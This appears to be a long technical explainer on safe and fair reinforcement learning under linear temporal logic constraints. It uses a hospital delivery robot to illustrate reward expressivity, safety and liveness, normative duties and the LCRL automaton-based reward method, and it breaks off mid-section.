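# Safe and Fair Reinforcement Learning under Linear Temporal Logic Constraints

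## What does it mean to constrain a learning agent with a temporal formula?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose better actions by trying them out and collecting numerical rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on whole sequences of events, such as "never enter this area" or "come back to this place again and again". Computer scientists first used it to specify how hardware and software should behave and to check systems against those specifications. To constrain a learning agent with a temporal formula, a designer writes the requirement in LTL, and an algorithm turns it into rewards, blocked actions or penalties that steer the learning. Most of the difficulty arises because the agent starts without a model of its environment and has to learn from experience what its actions do.

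### A robot, two wards and a corridor

A delivery robot in a small hospital, for example, might move between five places, which are its states: a hall, where it starts, ward A, ward B, a lobby, and a restricted corridor that it must keep out of. From the hall, the robot has three actions: go to ward A, take the short way to ward B, or take the long way to ward B through the lobby, which takes one extra step. The short way runs along a sloping floor past the corridor's open door, and one trip in ten ends in the corridor. The other routes are reliable. From either ward, and from the corridor, the only action leads back to the hall.

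A model of this kind, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, is a Markov decision process (MDP). Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, s₀, P, AP, L), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state, P the transition probabilities, AP a set of basic facts, and L a function that gives each state a label, the set of facts that hold there. The robot needs three facts, called A, B and unsafe. Ward A has the label {A}, ward B has {B}, the corridor has {unsafe}, and the hall and the lobby have the empty label {}.

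Formulas refer only to labels, so a designer can write one without a floor plan, but the formula constrains the robot as intended only if the labels are right. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning task structure from labels assume a perfect detector, but real sensors make mistakes. If the robot's sensors confuse the corridor with the lobby, a formula about the corridor will be checked against a route the robot didn't take.

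A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The simplest sort fixes one action per state ("from the hall, always take the long way"); others choose at random with set probabilities, or take the past into account. To compare policies, reinforcement learning normally uses the expected discounted return, the average of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₙ is the reward at step n and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the designer pays 1 for each arrival in ward B and sets γ to 0.8. The first trip by the short way is then worth 0.9, because it succeeds nine times in ten. By the long way it is worth only 0.8, because the certain reward comes one step later. A robot that earns rewards for deliveries alone will learn to run past the open door.

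It can learn this without ever estimating that one trip in ten goes wrong. Q-learning, the method on which much of this field builds, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and choosing well afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

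The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and μ is the learning rate, here 0.5. All entries start at zero. The robot takes the short way, reaches ward B and collects 1, so Q(hall, short way) becomes 0.5. It drives back to the hall without a reward, and Q(ward B, return) becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, because the best action in the hall now has a value of 0.5. On the next trip it slips into the corridor, and Q(hall, short way) drops to 0.25. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, state the standard guarantee that the table leads to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

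### Where rewards per state run out

Now the robot must deliver to ward A and then to ward B. From the hall, it should go to ward A if it has not been there yet and to ward B if it has. A reward that depends only on the current place and action cannot distinguish these cases, because the robot is in the same hall in both.

The failure does not depend on a clumsy choice of numbers. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, cite the classical theorem that, with bounded rewards and finitely many actions, some optimal policy fixes a single action for each state. In the hospital, a policy of that kind sends the robot from the hall to ward A for ever, or towards ward B for ever. So whatever rewards the designer attaches to places and moves, at least one of the policies that score best never carries out the order. (A robot that tossed a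 coin in the hall would carry it out sooner or later, but a reward that made coin-tossing optimal would rate both of the fixed choices just as highly.)

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that for each of three notions of a task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories), there are environments and tasks that no reward of this memoryless kind can capture. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes every action optimal in every state, so the two policies that repeat a single action also become optimal. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Such tasks also turned up when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies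 in small environments. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly all settings there was at least one that a reward could not express.

The solution is to add memory to the state. If the robot's state also records whether it has been to ward A, then "hall, A still to do" and "hall, A done" are different states, and an ordinary reward on the enlarged state space is enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues do the same for a robot that must fetch coffee and then bring it to an office. Their reward depends on history when the state is only the robot's position, but not when the state also includes the stage of the task. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that the best policy for an LTL formula needs memory in general.

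Hand-written penalties also go wrong in a subtler way, even when the order of events doesn't matter. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, adapted here to the hospital robot with a different floor plan. The robot should reach a ward without ever entering the corridor. One route crosses the corridor for exactly one step and then reaches the ward. The other route avoids the corridor with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the robot enters it and gets stuck there permanently. The first route always violates the requirement, so the second is better for every p below 1.

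Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for arrival and a penalty of r for each step in the corridor, and sets γ to 0.8. The crossing then has a return of 0.8 − r. On the second route, arrival contributes 0.8(1 − p), and getting stuck incurs a penalty of r at every later step, for a discounted total of 5r, so the return is 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. With p = 0.1, the second route has the higher return once r exceeds 0.16. With p = 0.3, it has the lower return for every positive r, and raising the penalty widens the gap because the expected penalty for getting stuck (1.5r) grows faster than the penalty for one certain crossing (r). The second route can have the higher return only if p is below 0.2. A designer who tuned the penalty on a dry floor would have to retune it on a wet one, and might find that no setting works.

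Littman and colleagues attribute the problem to the discounted return, which measures how often the agent is expected to visit each state, whereas the requirement depends only on whether it visits at all. One bit of memory also fixes this, because the penalty can then apply only to the first entry and no longer grows with the time the robot spends stuck.

### The formulas and their meaning

LTL builds its formulas from basic facts p by the grammar

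φ ::= true | p | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | X φ | φ U φ

where ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not", X is "next" and U is "until". Two further operators are abbreviations: F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬φ. Many papers draw X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box.

A formula is true or false at a given step of an infinite sequence of labels, depending on the labels from that step on. A basic fact holds if the label at that step contains it. X φ holds if φ holds at the next step. ψ U φ ("ψ until φ") holds if φ holds at some step j, either the current step or a later one, and ψ holds at every step before j, starting from the current one. "Until" therefore requires φ to hold eventually. Here is the start of one of the robot's runs, which repeats steps 0 to 4 forever.

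| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | hall | ward A | hall | lobby | ward B | hall | ward A |
| Label | {} | {A} | {} | {} | {B} | {} | {A} |

From step 0, X A is true and X B is false, because the label at step 1 contains only A. F B is true because the robot visits B at step 4. ¬B U A is true, since the robot reaches A at step 1 without visiting B first. The same formula is false from step 2, because the robot reaches B (step 4) before it returns to A (step 6). G ¬unsafe is true because the cycle never touches the corridor. G F A is also true, since the robot visits ward A again after every step.

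The order "A, then B" is written F(A ∧ F B), which steps 1 and 4 satisfy. This formula allows a visit to B before the first visit to A. A designer can rule that out by writing (¬B U A) ∧ F B instead. Such small differences are easy to miss in English, and catching them in the formula also takes some practice.

Because the outcome of taking the short way is random, a policy usually has several possible runs, some of which satisfy the formula. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the chance that a run from the starting state satisfies the formula. For the order with the corridor ruled out, F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬unsafe, a robot that visits A, takes the short way once and then moves only between the hall and ward A has a satisfaction probability of 0.9. If it takes the long way instead, the probability is 1. If the order is changed to an endless patrol, G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬unsafe, a robot that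 takes the short way on every round has a 35% chance of staying safe for ten rounds, but its satisfaction probability is 0 because it will eventually enter an unsafe state over an infinite run. The long way still gives a probability of 1.

The usual aim is to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, but "satisfies" can have a weaker meaning. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2018) define a policy as satisfying a formula if the probability that a run satisfies it is above zero, so a robot that ended up in the corridor in 99 runs out of 100 would pass. Their algorithm has a much stronger aim, which is to maximize that probability.

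"Constrain" can mean more than one thing. In a constrained MDP, which a later section covers, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping another below a limit. Hasanbeig and colleagues distinguish their approach from this one. They build satisfaction of the formula into the return, so satisfying the formula becomes the agent's objective.

Rewards can express some objectives that LTL cannot. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It proves that LTL and reward machines (finite-state machines that output rewards, introduced by Toro Icarte and colleagues) can each express a task that the other cannot. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so F B holds whether the delivery happens at step 2 or step 2,000. A designer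 who cares about speed has to specify that separately.

### Violations that show and violations that never do

The patrol formula contains two kinds of requirements. If the robot enters the corridor at step 7, it violates G ¬unsafe, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A month without a visit to ward B does not violate G F B, because the robot may still make the required visits later.

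Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this difference. They define a property as a set of infinite sequences. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be continued into an infinite sequence in the set. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, writes the second definition as Prefixes(L) = Σ*, meaning that every finite sequence is the beginning of some sequence in L. Alpern and Schneider count "first come, first served" as safety, since serving a later request before an earlier one is an identifiable event. Guaranteed service, meaning that every request is eventually served, is liveness.

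Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, ¬B U A requires that B not occur before A (safety) and that A eventually occur (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a given property P, the safety property is the smallest one that contains P. The liveness property consists of P and all the sequences that violate the safety property, so the intersection of the two is exactly P.

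A monitor on the robot can detect a violation of a safety property as soon as it happens, and with a good enough model, a filter can intervene beforehand. But no one can tell from a finite log that the robot has violated the liveness property G F B, so evidence about liveness has to come from reasoning about the policy and the environment together.

The word "fairness" has two senses here. Recurrence fairness, the logician's sense, is a liveness property which requires that no process or request is neglected forever. For example, G F A ∧ G F B requires the robot to keep returning to both wards. Social fairness means equitable treatment of the people or groups affected by the decisions. A robot that visits ward A a hundred times for each visit to ward B may well be socially unfair even though it satisfies the formula.

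### The trained robot and the robot in training

Suppose the robot has finished learning and always takes the long way, and its satisfaction probability for the patrol is 1. With plain Q-learning, it learned that the short way is dangerous by taking it. In fifty tries, it enters the corridor five times on average, and the chance that it never enters is about 1 in 200. The guarantee for Q-learning even depends on such tries, since it requires the agent to repeat every action in every state infinitely often. The satisfaction probability covers only runs of the finished policy from the starting state, so it does not reflect what happened during training.

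Breaking a rule during training hardly matters in a simulator, but it does in a hospital. Hasanbeig and colleagues observe in their 2020 paper that most work on safe reinforcement learning makes the trained agent less likely to break a rule but does not make exploration during training safe. They find two assumptions behind existing exploration methods. "Soft safety" means that the agent may visit unsafe states during learning, whatever the consequences. "Ergodicity" means that the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy, so no mistake is permanent. The hospital in the example is ergodic because the robot can drive back out of the corridor. If there were a flight of stairs behind the door, the assumption would fail, because the robot could fall and be unable to return.

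Hasanbeig and colleagues model a better way of learning on the trainee helicopter pilot, who lifts off slightly, lands at once, and gradually lengthens the hover, always keeping a safe landing within reach. The manoeuvres the pilot will eventually master are not yet safe on the first day. Permanently banning everything that looks risky at the start would therefore also prevent the agent from learning some of what it needs, so the set of permitted actions has to grow with its knowledge. For this reason, Hasanbeig and colleagues treat safety during training separately from the formula. The formula may contain its own safety requirement, but that requirement applies to the agent after deployment.

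Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening had begun this work at the University of Oxford, where in January 2018 they published logically-constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), a method that derives rewards from a finite machine equivalent to the formula. They presented it as the first algorithm for this purpose that is model-free, meaning that it never estimates the transition probabilities. In an overview of the programme, *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2019), they named guarantees both during and after learning as the goal. The cautious agent of 2020 combines LCRL with a "safe padding", the changing set of actions that the agent considers safe enough to try.

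## What can the formulas say beyond patrolling and avoiding?

The robot's patrol formula, G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬unsafe, describes what roboticists call a surveillance task, in which the robot visits a and b again and again and never visits c. A hospital would also want the robot to stop when an alarm sounds, answer requests in time, and stay out of some rooms until it has permission. LTL can express these requirements with the same operators if the labels include a few more facts, such as alarm or request. Two more connectives make the formulas shorter. φ ∨ ψ means "φ or ψ", and φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".

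### Reactions and deadlines

The "next" operator, X, is enough to express an immediate reaction. The formula G(alarm → X stop) requires the robot to stand still one step after every alarm. The run {}, {alarm}, {stop}, followed by empty labels forever, satisfies it. The run {}, {alarm}, {}, {stop} violates it because the robot stops one step too late. A run without any alarm also satisfies the formula, because no alarm ever triggers the requirement. This causes problems once an agent earns rewards for satisfying such rules.

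Nested nexts give a deadline. To require a delivery within three steps of every request, a designer can write

G(request → X(delivery ∨ X(delivery ∨ X delivery)))

The run {request}, {}, {}, {delivery}, followed by empty labels, meets the deadline. Adding one more empty label before the delivery makes the run miss the deadline. LTL has no numerals, so a longer deadline needs a longer formula. Yang and colleagues give the example "a holds for 100 steps", which takes a conjunction of 100 terms.

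A program that checks the deadline while the robot moves also has to remember how much time is left. It can do so with an automaton, a finite machine that reads one label per step:

```
      request         no delivery       no delivery       no delivery
idle ---------> 3 left ---------> 2 left ---------> 1 left ---------> failed
```

From each of the three waiting states, a delivery leads back to "idle", or to "3 left" if the same label also contains a new request. The machine never leaves "failed". A second request during the wait changes nothing, because a delivery that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. For example, the labels {request}, {request}, {}, {delivery} take the machine from "idle" to "3 left", "2 left", "1 left" and back to "idle".

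A deadline of k steps therefore needs k + 2 states. If the delivery must instead come exactly k steps after each request, every request has its own due date, and the machine must track which of the last k steps contained one. That takes 2ᵏ states plus the failed one. Delivery within 20 steps needs 22 states, while delivery after exactly 20 steps needs more than a million. The agent's state has to include the machine's state, so the choice of wording can determine whether a table of values is still feasible.

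### Waiting for something that may never come

The operator U ("until") can express that one event must come before another. If the robot needs a permit to enter an isolation room, the formula is ¬enter U permit. The run {}, {permit}, {enter} satisfies it, whatever follows, and {}, {enter}, {permit} violates it. The formula is also false if the staff never issue a permit, even if the robot never enters the room, because U requires the permit to arrive eventually.

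This operator is the strong until. The weak until, ψ W φ, drops the requirement that φ eventually holds and abbreviates (ψ U φ) ∨ G ψ. If no permit ever comes, every policy satisfies ¬enter U permit with probability 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer waiting over walking straight in. Under ¬enter W permit, a robot that waits satisfies the formula with probability 1, and one that walks in satisfies it with probability 0. The strong version makes more sense when the awaited event is part of the robot's own task, as in ¬B U A. Under both versions, a single permit covers all later entries.

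### Requests, sequences and settling down

Without a time limit, the delivery rule becomes a response formula, G(request → F delivery). A run that repeats {request}, {}, {delivery} forever satisfies it, while a run with one request followed by empty labels forever violates it. A single delivery after three requests in a row is enough for all three, because the formula doesn't require a separate delivery for each request.

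Further nesting extends the pattern F(A ∧ F B) to longer ordered tasks. If the robot has to collect medicine first, F(pharmacy ∧ F(A ∧ F B)) requires it to visit the pharmacy, then ward A, then ward B. A robot that visits ward A, then the pharmacy, then ward B, and then parks violates the formula because it never reaches ward A after the pharmacy.

Order is harder to impose on a patrol. A designer might try G F(A ∧ F B), but this is equivalent to G F A ∧ G F B, since a robot that visits both wards infinitely often always has another visit to B ahead of it. To make the robot alternate, the designer has to forbid a second visit to one ward before the next visit to the other:

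F A ∧ G(A → X(¬A U B)) ∧ G(B → X(¬B U A))

The last pattern is stability. F G docked requires the robot to eventually reach its charging dock and stay there forever. A robot that keeps docking and leaving forever satisfies G F docked but violates F G docked. Yang and colleagues illustrate the basic forms with three textbook control problems: keeping a pole upright is G up, getting a car to its goal is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up.

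### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

These patterns differ in how a growing log can provide evidence for or against them. Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* sorts temporal properties into classes on this basis. One way to picture the classes is a lamp that turns green or red after each step, depending only on the log so far. A formula's class depends on what pattern of colours makes the infinite run acceptable.

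| Class | A run satisfies the formula if | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | the first H labels settle the matter, for some fixed H | a three-step deadline for a request at step 0 only |
| Guarantee | the lamp is green at least once | F(A ∧ F B), ¬enter U permit |
| Safety | the lamp is green at every step | G ¬unsafe, G(alarm → X stop), ¬enter W permit |
| Obligation | it meets a logical combination of guarantee and safety formulas | F A ∧ G ¬unsafe |
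| Recurrence | the lamp is green infinitely often | G F A, G(request → F delivery) |
| Persistence | the lamp is red only finitely often | F G docked |
| Reactivity | it meets a logical combination of recurrence and persistence formulas | G F request → G F delivery |

The classes overlap, since finitary formulas belong to both guarantee and safety, and obligation formulas belong to both recurrence and persistence. The three-step deadline for all requests is a safety formula. The open-ended response formula is a recurrence formula, because it requires a lamp that is green whenever no request is waiting to be green infinitely often. Replacing strong until with weak until moves the permit rule from guarantee to safety, so a monitor can catch every violation when it happens.

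The two-ward patrol is also a recurrence formula, although it has several parts. Manna (2009) shows in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* how to merge two recurrence conditions into one. For the hospital, the lamp turns green when the robot arrives in ward B and has visited ward A since it was last in B. If the lamp turns green infinitely often, the robot keeps visiting both wards. G ¬unsafe can be included by keeping the lamp red after the robot first enters the corridor.

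Most formulas that people write seem to be low in the hierarchy. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the developers of the temporal logic library Spot, classifies a catalogue of 55 LTL patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. With each pattern counted only in the narrowest class that contains it, there are 37 safety patterns, 12 recurrence, 2 obligation, 2 reactivity, 1 guarantee and 1 persistence. All but three have a deterministic Büchi automaton, a machine that has at most one possible next state at each step and accepts a run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

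F G docked has no such automaton. The automaton would have to detect when the robot docks for the last time, but the log up to that point is the same whether or not the robot will leave again. The classes also affect what a learner can guarantee after finitely many trials, which a later section covers.

### Where LTL runs out

Some requirements fit none of these classes because no LTL formula can express them. One example is "deliveries to ward B never outnumber deliveries to ward A", which requires an unbounded count. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic automaton with finitely many states. If the robot keeps delivering to ward A, the automaton must at some point be in the same state after i deliveries as after some larger number j. Suppose j deliveries to ward B follow. This is allowed after j deliveries to A and is a violation after only i, but the automaton must accept both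 sequences or reject both. A fixed limit on the difference avoids the problem because finitely many states can track it. A later section explains why this matters for fairness between wards.

LTL can't express everything that a finite automaton can. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, note that Büchi automata are more expressive than most temporal logics. A standard example of a property that LTL can't express is "A holds at every even step, and anything may happen at odd steps", which a two-state automaton can check.

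An LTL formula can't express probabilities, because it describes a single run and a probability depends on all the runs a policy could produce. A designer can require the whole formula to hold with probability at least 0.99, but can't write "after every alarm, the chance of stopping is at least 0.99" inside it. A formula also can't compare runs, as in "two patients who differ only in name wait equally long". HyperLTL was designed for such comparisons.

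LTL also counts time in steps, and a step may take two seconds in the hall and forty in a lift. Signal temporal logic instead attaches intervals of real time to the operators, and its basic facts are inequalities over measured quantities. For example, G(alarm → F[0,2] speed ≤ 0.1) requires the robot to slow to 0.1 metres per second or less within two seconds of every alarm. Signal temporal logic can also measure by how much a run meets or misses a requirement. If the speed must always be at most 1.5 metres per second, a run with a top speed of 1.2 satisfies the requirement with a margin of 0.3, while a run with a top speed of 1.6 violates it with a margin of −0.1.

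### Runs that end

Agents usually train in episodes that end after some number of steps, so researchers often use finite-trace LTL (LTLf). LTLf has the same grammar as LTL, but its operators have slightly different meanings. F φ requires φ at some step of the episode, G φ requires it at every step, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next one. An alarm at the last step therefore violates G(alarm → X stop). But every formula is either true or false when the episode ends, so it is sufficient to use an ordinary finite automaton and check its state at the end.

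In LTLf, the repeating patterns G F A and F G A change meaning, and both are true exactly when the robot finishes in ward A. G F A requires "eventually A" to hold at every step, including the last, where it can only mean "A now". If a designer copied the patrol formula into LTLf, it would require the robot to finish in both wards at once, which no run can do.

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) also replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. A true-or-false formula often gives an agent no reward until it has completed the whole task. With degrees, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" (F) takes the largest value along the run, and "always" (G) takes the smallest. If "close to ward B" has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 along a run, then F close is 0.7 and G close is 0.2. Adalat and Belardinelli report that rewards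 built this way did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and in some environments led to better task completion and faster learning.

### Duties, exceptions and breaches

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) argues that LTL suits legal and ethical rules less well than it appears to. "Stop if there are pedestrians at the crossing" seems to translate directly into G(pedestrians → stop). But the paper draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, in which "you must stop" is a different kind of statement from "you always stop".

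They first prove that no LTL formula can stand for an obligation itself. Suppose a formula O were true of exactly the runs that comply with "you must stop". Its negation, ¬O, would then stand for the permission "you need not stop". No run can violate a permission, so ¬O would be true of every run. A run in which the car stops would then satisfy both O and ¬O, which is impossible.

The proof depends on equating truth with compliance for both the permission and the duty. A designer who only wants to constrain an agent just needs a formula that describes the runs that break no rule, and Neufeld and colleagues agree that this is still possible. For a single duty to do p when q holds, G(q → p) is enough.

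Practical problems start when duties interact. Suppose the robot must keep out of the corridor but must also bring emergency medicine to ward B within a time that only the corridor allows. In any run with an emergency, the robot then breaks at least one of the two rules. People handle such conflicts by ranking duties or making exceptions. LTL has no built-in way to do either, so the designer must write each exception into the condition of the rule ("keep out unless there is an emergency").

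Neufeld and colleagues automate this work. Their algorithm checks every possible label, uses a theorem prover to find the duties that apply to it, and forbids the label if any duty is unmet. There are 2ⁿ labels for n basic facts, but the algorithm needs to run only once, before training.

Many duties are also difficult to express because they concern actions, while labels describe states. Neufeld and colleagues test their method on a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. To forbid cutting down a tree, they have to describe the action by its effect, so the formula forbids the merchant from being at a tree in one step and at a piece of wood in the next. This also forbids walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies.

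The hardest cases are duties that arise when another duty is breached. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a car that should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the one behind comes closer, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. The older textbook example is "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently".

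Neufeld and colleagues show that a single formula handles such pairs badly. If the formula requires full compliance, the second duty is redundant, because it applies only when a run breaks the first. If the formula also accepts runs that break the first duty but fulfil the second, then in most cases the first is redundant, and a gentle murder satisfies the formula just as well as no murder.

The merchant runs into both problems. It must avoid areas with bandits, and if it enters one, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. Every route from its home crosses one such area, so the merchant can't leave home under the strict formula. Under the lenient one, its best route goes through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues picked these routes by hand from those that satisfy the formulas, because the software for enforcing the formulas was still under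 development. The example therefore shows what the formulas allow but doesn't show how a trained agent would behave.

A formula that is either true or false can rank outcomes on only two levels, but the merchant needs at least three: no breach, a breach with amends, and a breach without amends.

### Restraining bolts

One way to get more levels is to use several formulas, each with its own reward. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced this idea in 2019 as the "restraining bolt", named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The agent keeps its ordinary rewards and earns an extra reward whenever it satisfies one of the LTLf formulas.

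Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), found that rewarding obedience at every step backfires for conditional duties. An agent obeys a rule such as "if you are at a tree, don't cut it down" at every step away from trees, so it earns the extra reward for doing nothing. In their worked example, the merchant gets 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, the discount factor is 0.9, and obedience earns r per step. Obeying the rule and delivering ore is better than breaking the rule once only if r is above 103.1, assuming the agent loses r only at the step where it breaks the rule. But obeying and delivering is better than lingering among the bandits to collect r only if r is below 60, so no value of r meets both conditions.

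Their "normative restraining bolt" reverses the scheme and penalises violations. The formula for a duty to do p when q holds becomes F(q ∧ ¬p), and the automaton resets after each violation so that it can detect the next one. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods there. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the unavoidable area, gave up its goods, and went around the second area even though the route through it offered more resources.

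So the penalties now provide the ranking that LTL lacks, and Neufeld and colleagues had to find them by trial and error. The right penalties depend on what the agent could gain by breaking each rule on this particular map, so they don't measure how important a duty is. The penalty is 5 points for breaking the main duty and 120 for breaking the fallback.

A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, derived the penalties from a ranking of the duties. They treat each duty as a separate objective and prove that a policy optimal for all of them minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. When the duties conflict and no such policy exists, the ranking determines which duty takes priority. However, finding penalties for two duties with this method took up to 256 GB of memory, according to Neufeld, Engesser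 and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also object to strict rankings. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They instead search for penalties that allow a small loss on a high-ranked duty in exchange for a large gain on a lower one. They tested this with neural networks playing Pac-Man under three duties: eat no ghosts, eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and pause for a turn after eating one. The first two conflict because any game that reaches a score of 100 breaks at least one of them.

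The best agent missed the score deadline in about 3% of games, compared with 73% for an agent trained without the duties. It ate 1.1 ghosts per game, compared with the other agent's 3.6, and almost never failed to pause. Its average score was lower, at 1,030 compared with 1,498, but it won slightly more games. The win rate depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With only the two conflicting duties, it was 82% for one algorithm and 18% for the other.

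### Which patterns the experiments test

These experiments cover a limited part of the hierarchy. The 2022 merchant tests include exceptions and breaches, but their formulas all have the form "always", some with a "next" inside. The later tests add deadlines set by events, such as sunset in the merchant game or a score in Pac-Man. These deadlines need a simpler automaton than deadlines counted in steps, because one waiting state is enough however long the wait lasts.

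Adalat and Belardinelli concentrate on reaching and safety, and illustrate their method with a sequence, ¬a U (a ∧ F b). Toro Icarte and colleagues also use a sequence, coffee delivery, as an example. The bolts and the graded rewards rely on finite runs. On a finite run, G F and F G describe only the last step, so these results provide no evidence about patrols, open-ended response or stability. In the catalogue that Spot's developers classified, recurrence is the narrowest class for 12 of the 55 patterns.

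## How does a formula become a reward?

Q-learning needs a numerical reward after every step, but whether the patrol formula is true depends on the whole infinite run. LCRL translates the formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to the robot's. It gives a reward when the automaton reaches a state that it must keep reaching for the formula to be true. A standard learning algorithm then uses these rewards to learn a policy.

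### From the formula to the automaton

No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes F G docked, but a nondeterministic one can by guessing which docking is the last. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a run if some series of choices visits accepting states infinitely often.

An automaton's guesses do no harm when it checks a finished run. But a learning agent has to make those guesses during the run, before chance has decided what happens next. Suppose the automaton had to guess, before each trip by the short way, whether the trip will end in the corridor. Either guess would sometimes be wrong, so the automaton would reject some runs that satisfy the formula, and the computed satisfaction probability would be too low.

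LCRL therefore uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), which it builds with a construction that Sickert and colleagues published in 2016. The states of an LDBA fall into an initial part and an accepting part. In the accepting part, every label leads to exactly one next state, no transition leads back out, and all the accepting states lie there. The machine crosses over by an ε-move, which changes its state without reading a label. In this construction the initial part is deterministic too, so the only choices left are when to cross and where to. For F G docked, the machine looks like this:

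```
                ε                not docked
searching ------------> settled ------------> failed
```

The machine stays in "searching" whatever it reads, and it stays in "settled" as long as the robot is docked. LCRL gives the agent the ε-move from "searching" to "settled" as an extra action, which doesn't move the robot. By taking it, the agent guesses that the robot has docked for good. If the robot later leaves the dock, the machine goes to "failed" and stays there. Guesses of this restricted kind do not lower the satisfaction probability, because an agent whose robot can remain docked loses nothing by guessing late.

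The usual alternative to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) is a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the LDBA's size is exponential rather than doubly exponential when no "until" occurs inside an "always"; otherwise, it is about as large as the Rabin automaton. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) reports that some other ways of building LDBAs produce automata unsuitable for computing probabilities.

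### Pairing the place with the progress

An LDBA can have several accepting sets, F₁ to Fₙ, in which case it accepts a run that visits every set infinitely often. This suits the patrol formula G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬unsafe. Four states are enough: "at A" if the latest label contains A, "at B" if it contains B, "between" if it contains neither, and "failed" once any label has contained unsafe. The accepting sets are F₁ = {at A} and F₂ = {at B}.

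The product MDP pairs each place s with each automaton state q. When an action takes the robot from s to s′, the automaton moves from q to the state q′ that it reaches by reading the label of s′, so

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′)

and every other combination has probability 0. From (hall, between), the short way leads to (ward B, at B) with probability 0.9 and to (corridor, failed) with probability 0.1. An ε-move leaves s unchanged and has probability 1.

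The hospital's product has 20 pairs, but LCRL never builds it. The agent keeps track of the current automaton state, reads the label of the place it has just reached, and looks up the next automaton state. It adds a pair to its Q-table only when the robot reaches that pair. None of this requires the transition probabilities, so the method remains model-free.

Hasanbeig and colleagues call the "failed" part of the automaton a non-accepting sink component, which is a group of states that the automaton cannot leave and that lacks at least one accepting set. A training episode ends as soon as the automaton enters one. LCRL gives zero reward there rather than a penalty, so only the loss of rewards it could have earned later deters the robot from the corridor.

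### The frontier, label by label

If LCRL rewarded every visit to an accepting state, the robot could drive back and forth between the hall and ward A and collect rewards forever. To prevent this, LCRL keeps a list, called the accepting frontier, of the accepting sets the automaton still has to visit. The list starts with all the sets. When the automaton enters a set on the list, the agent earns a positive reward (here 1) and LCRL removes the set. When the automaton enters the last remaining set, LCRL resets the list to all the sets except that one. Here is the frontier for eight labels of a patrol that starts in the hall.

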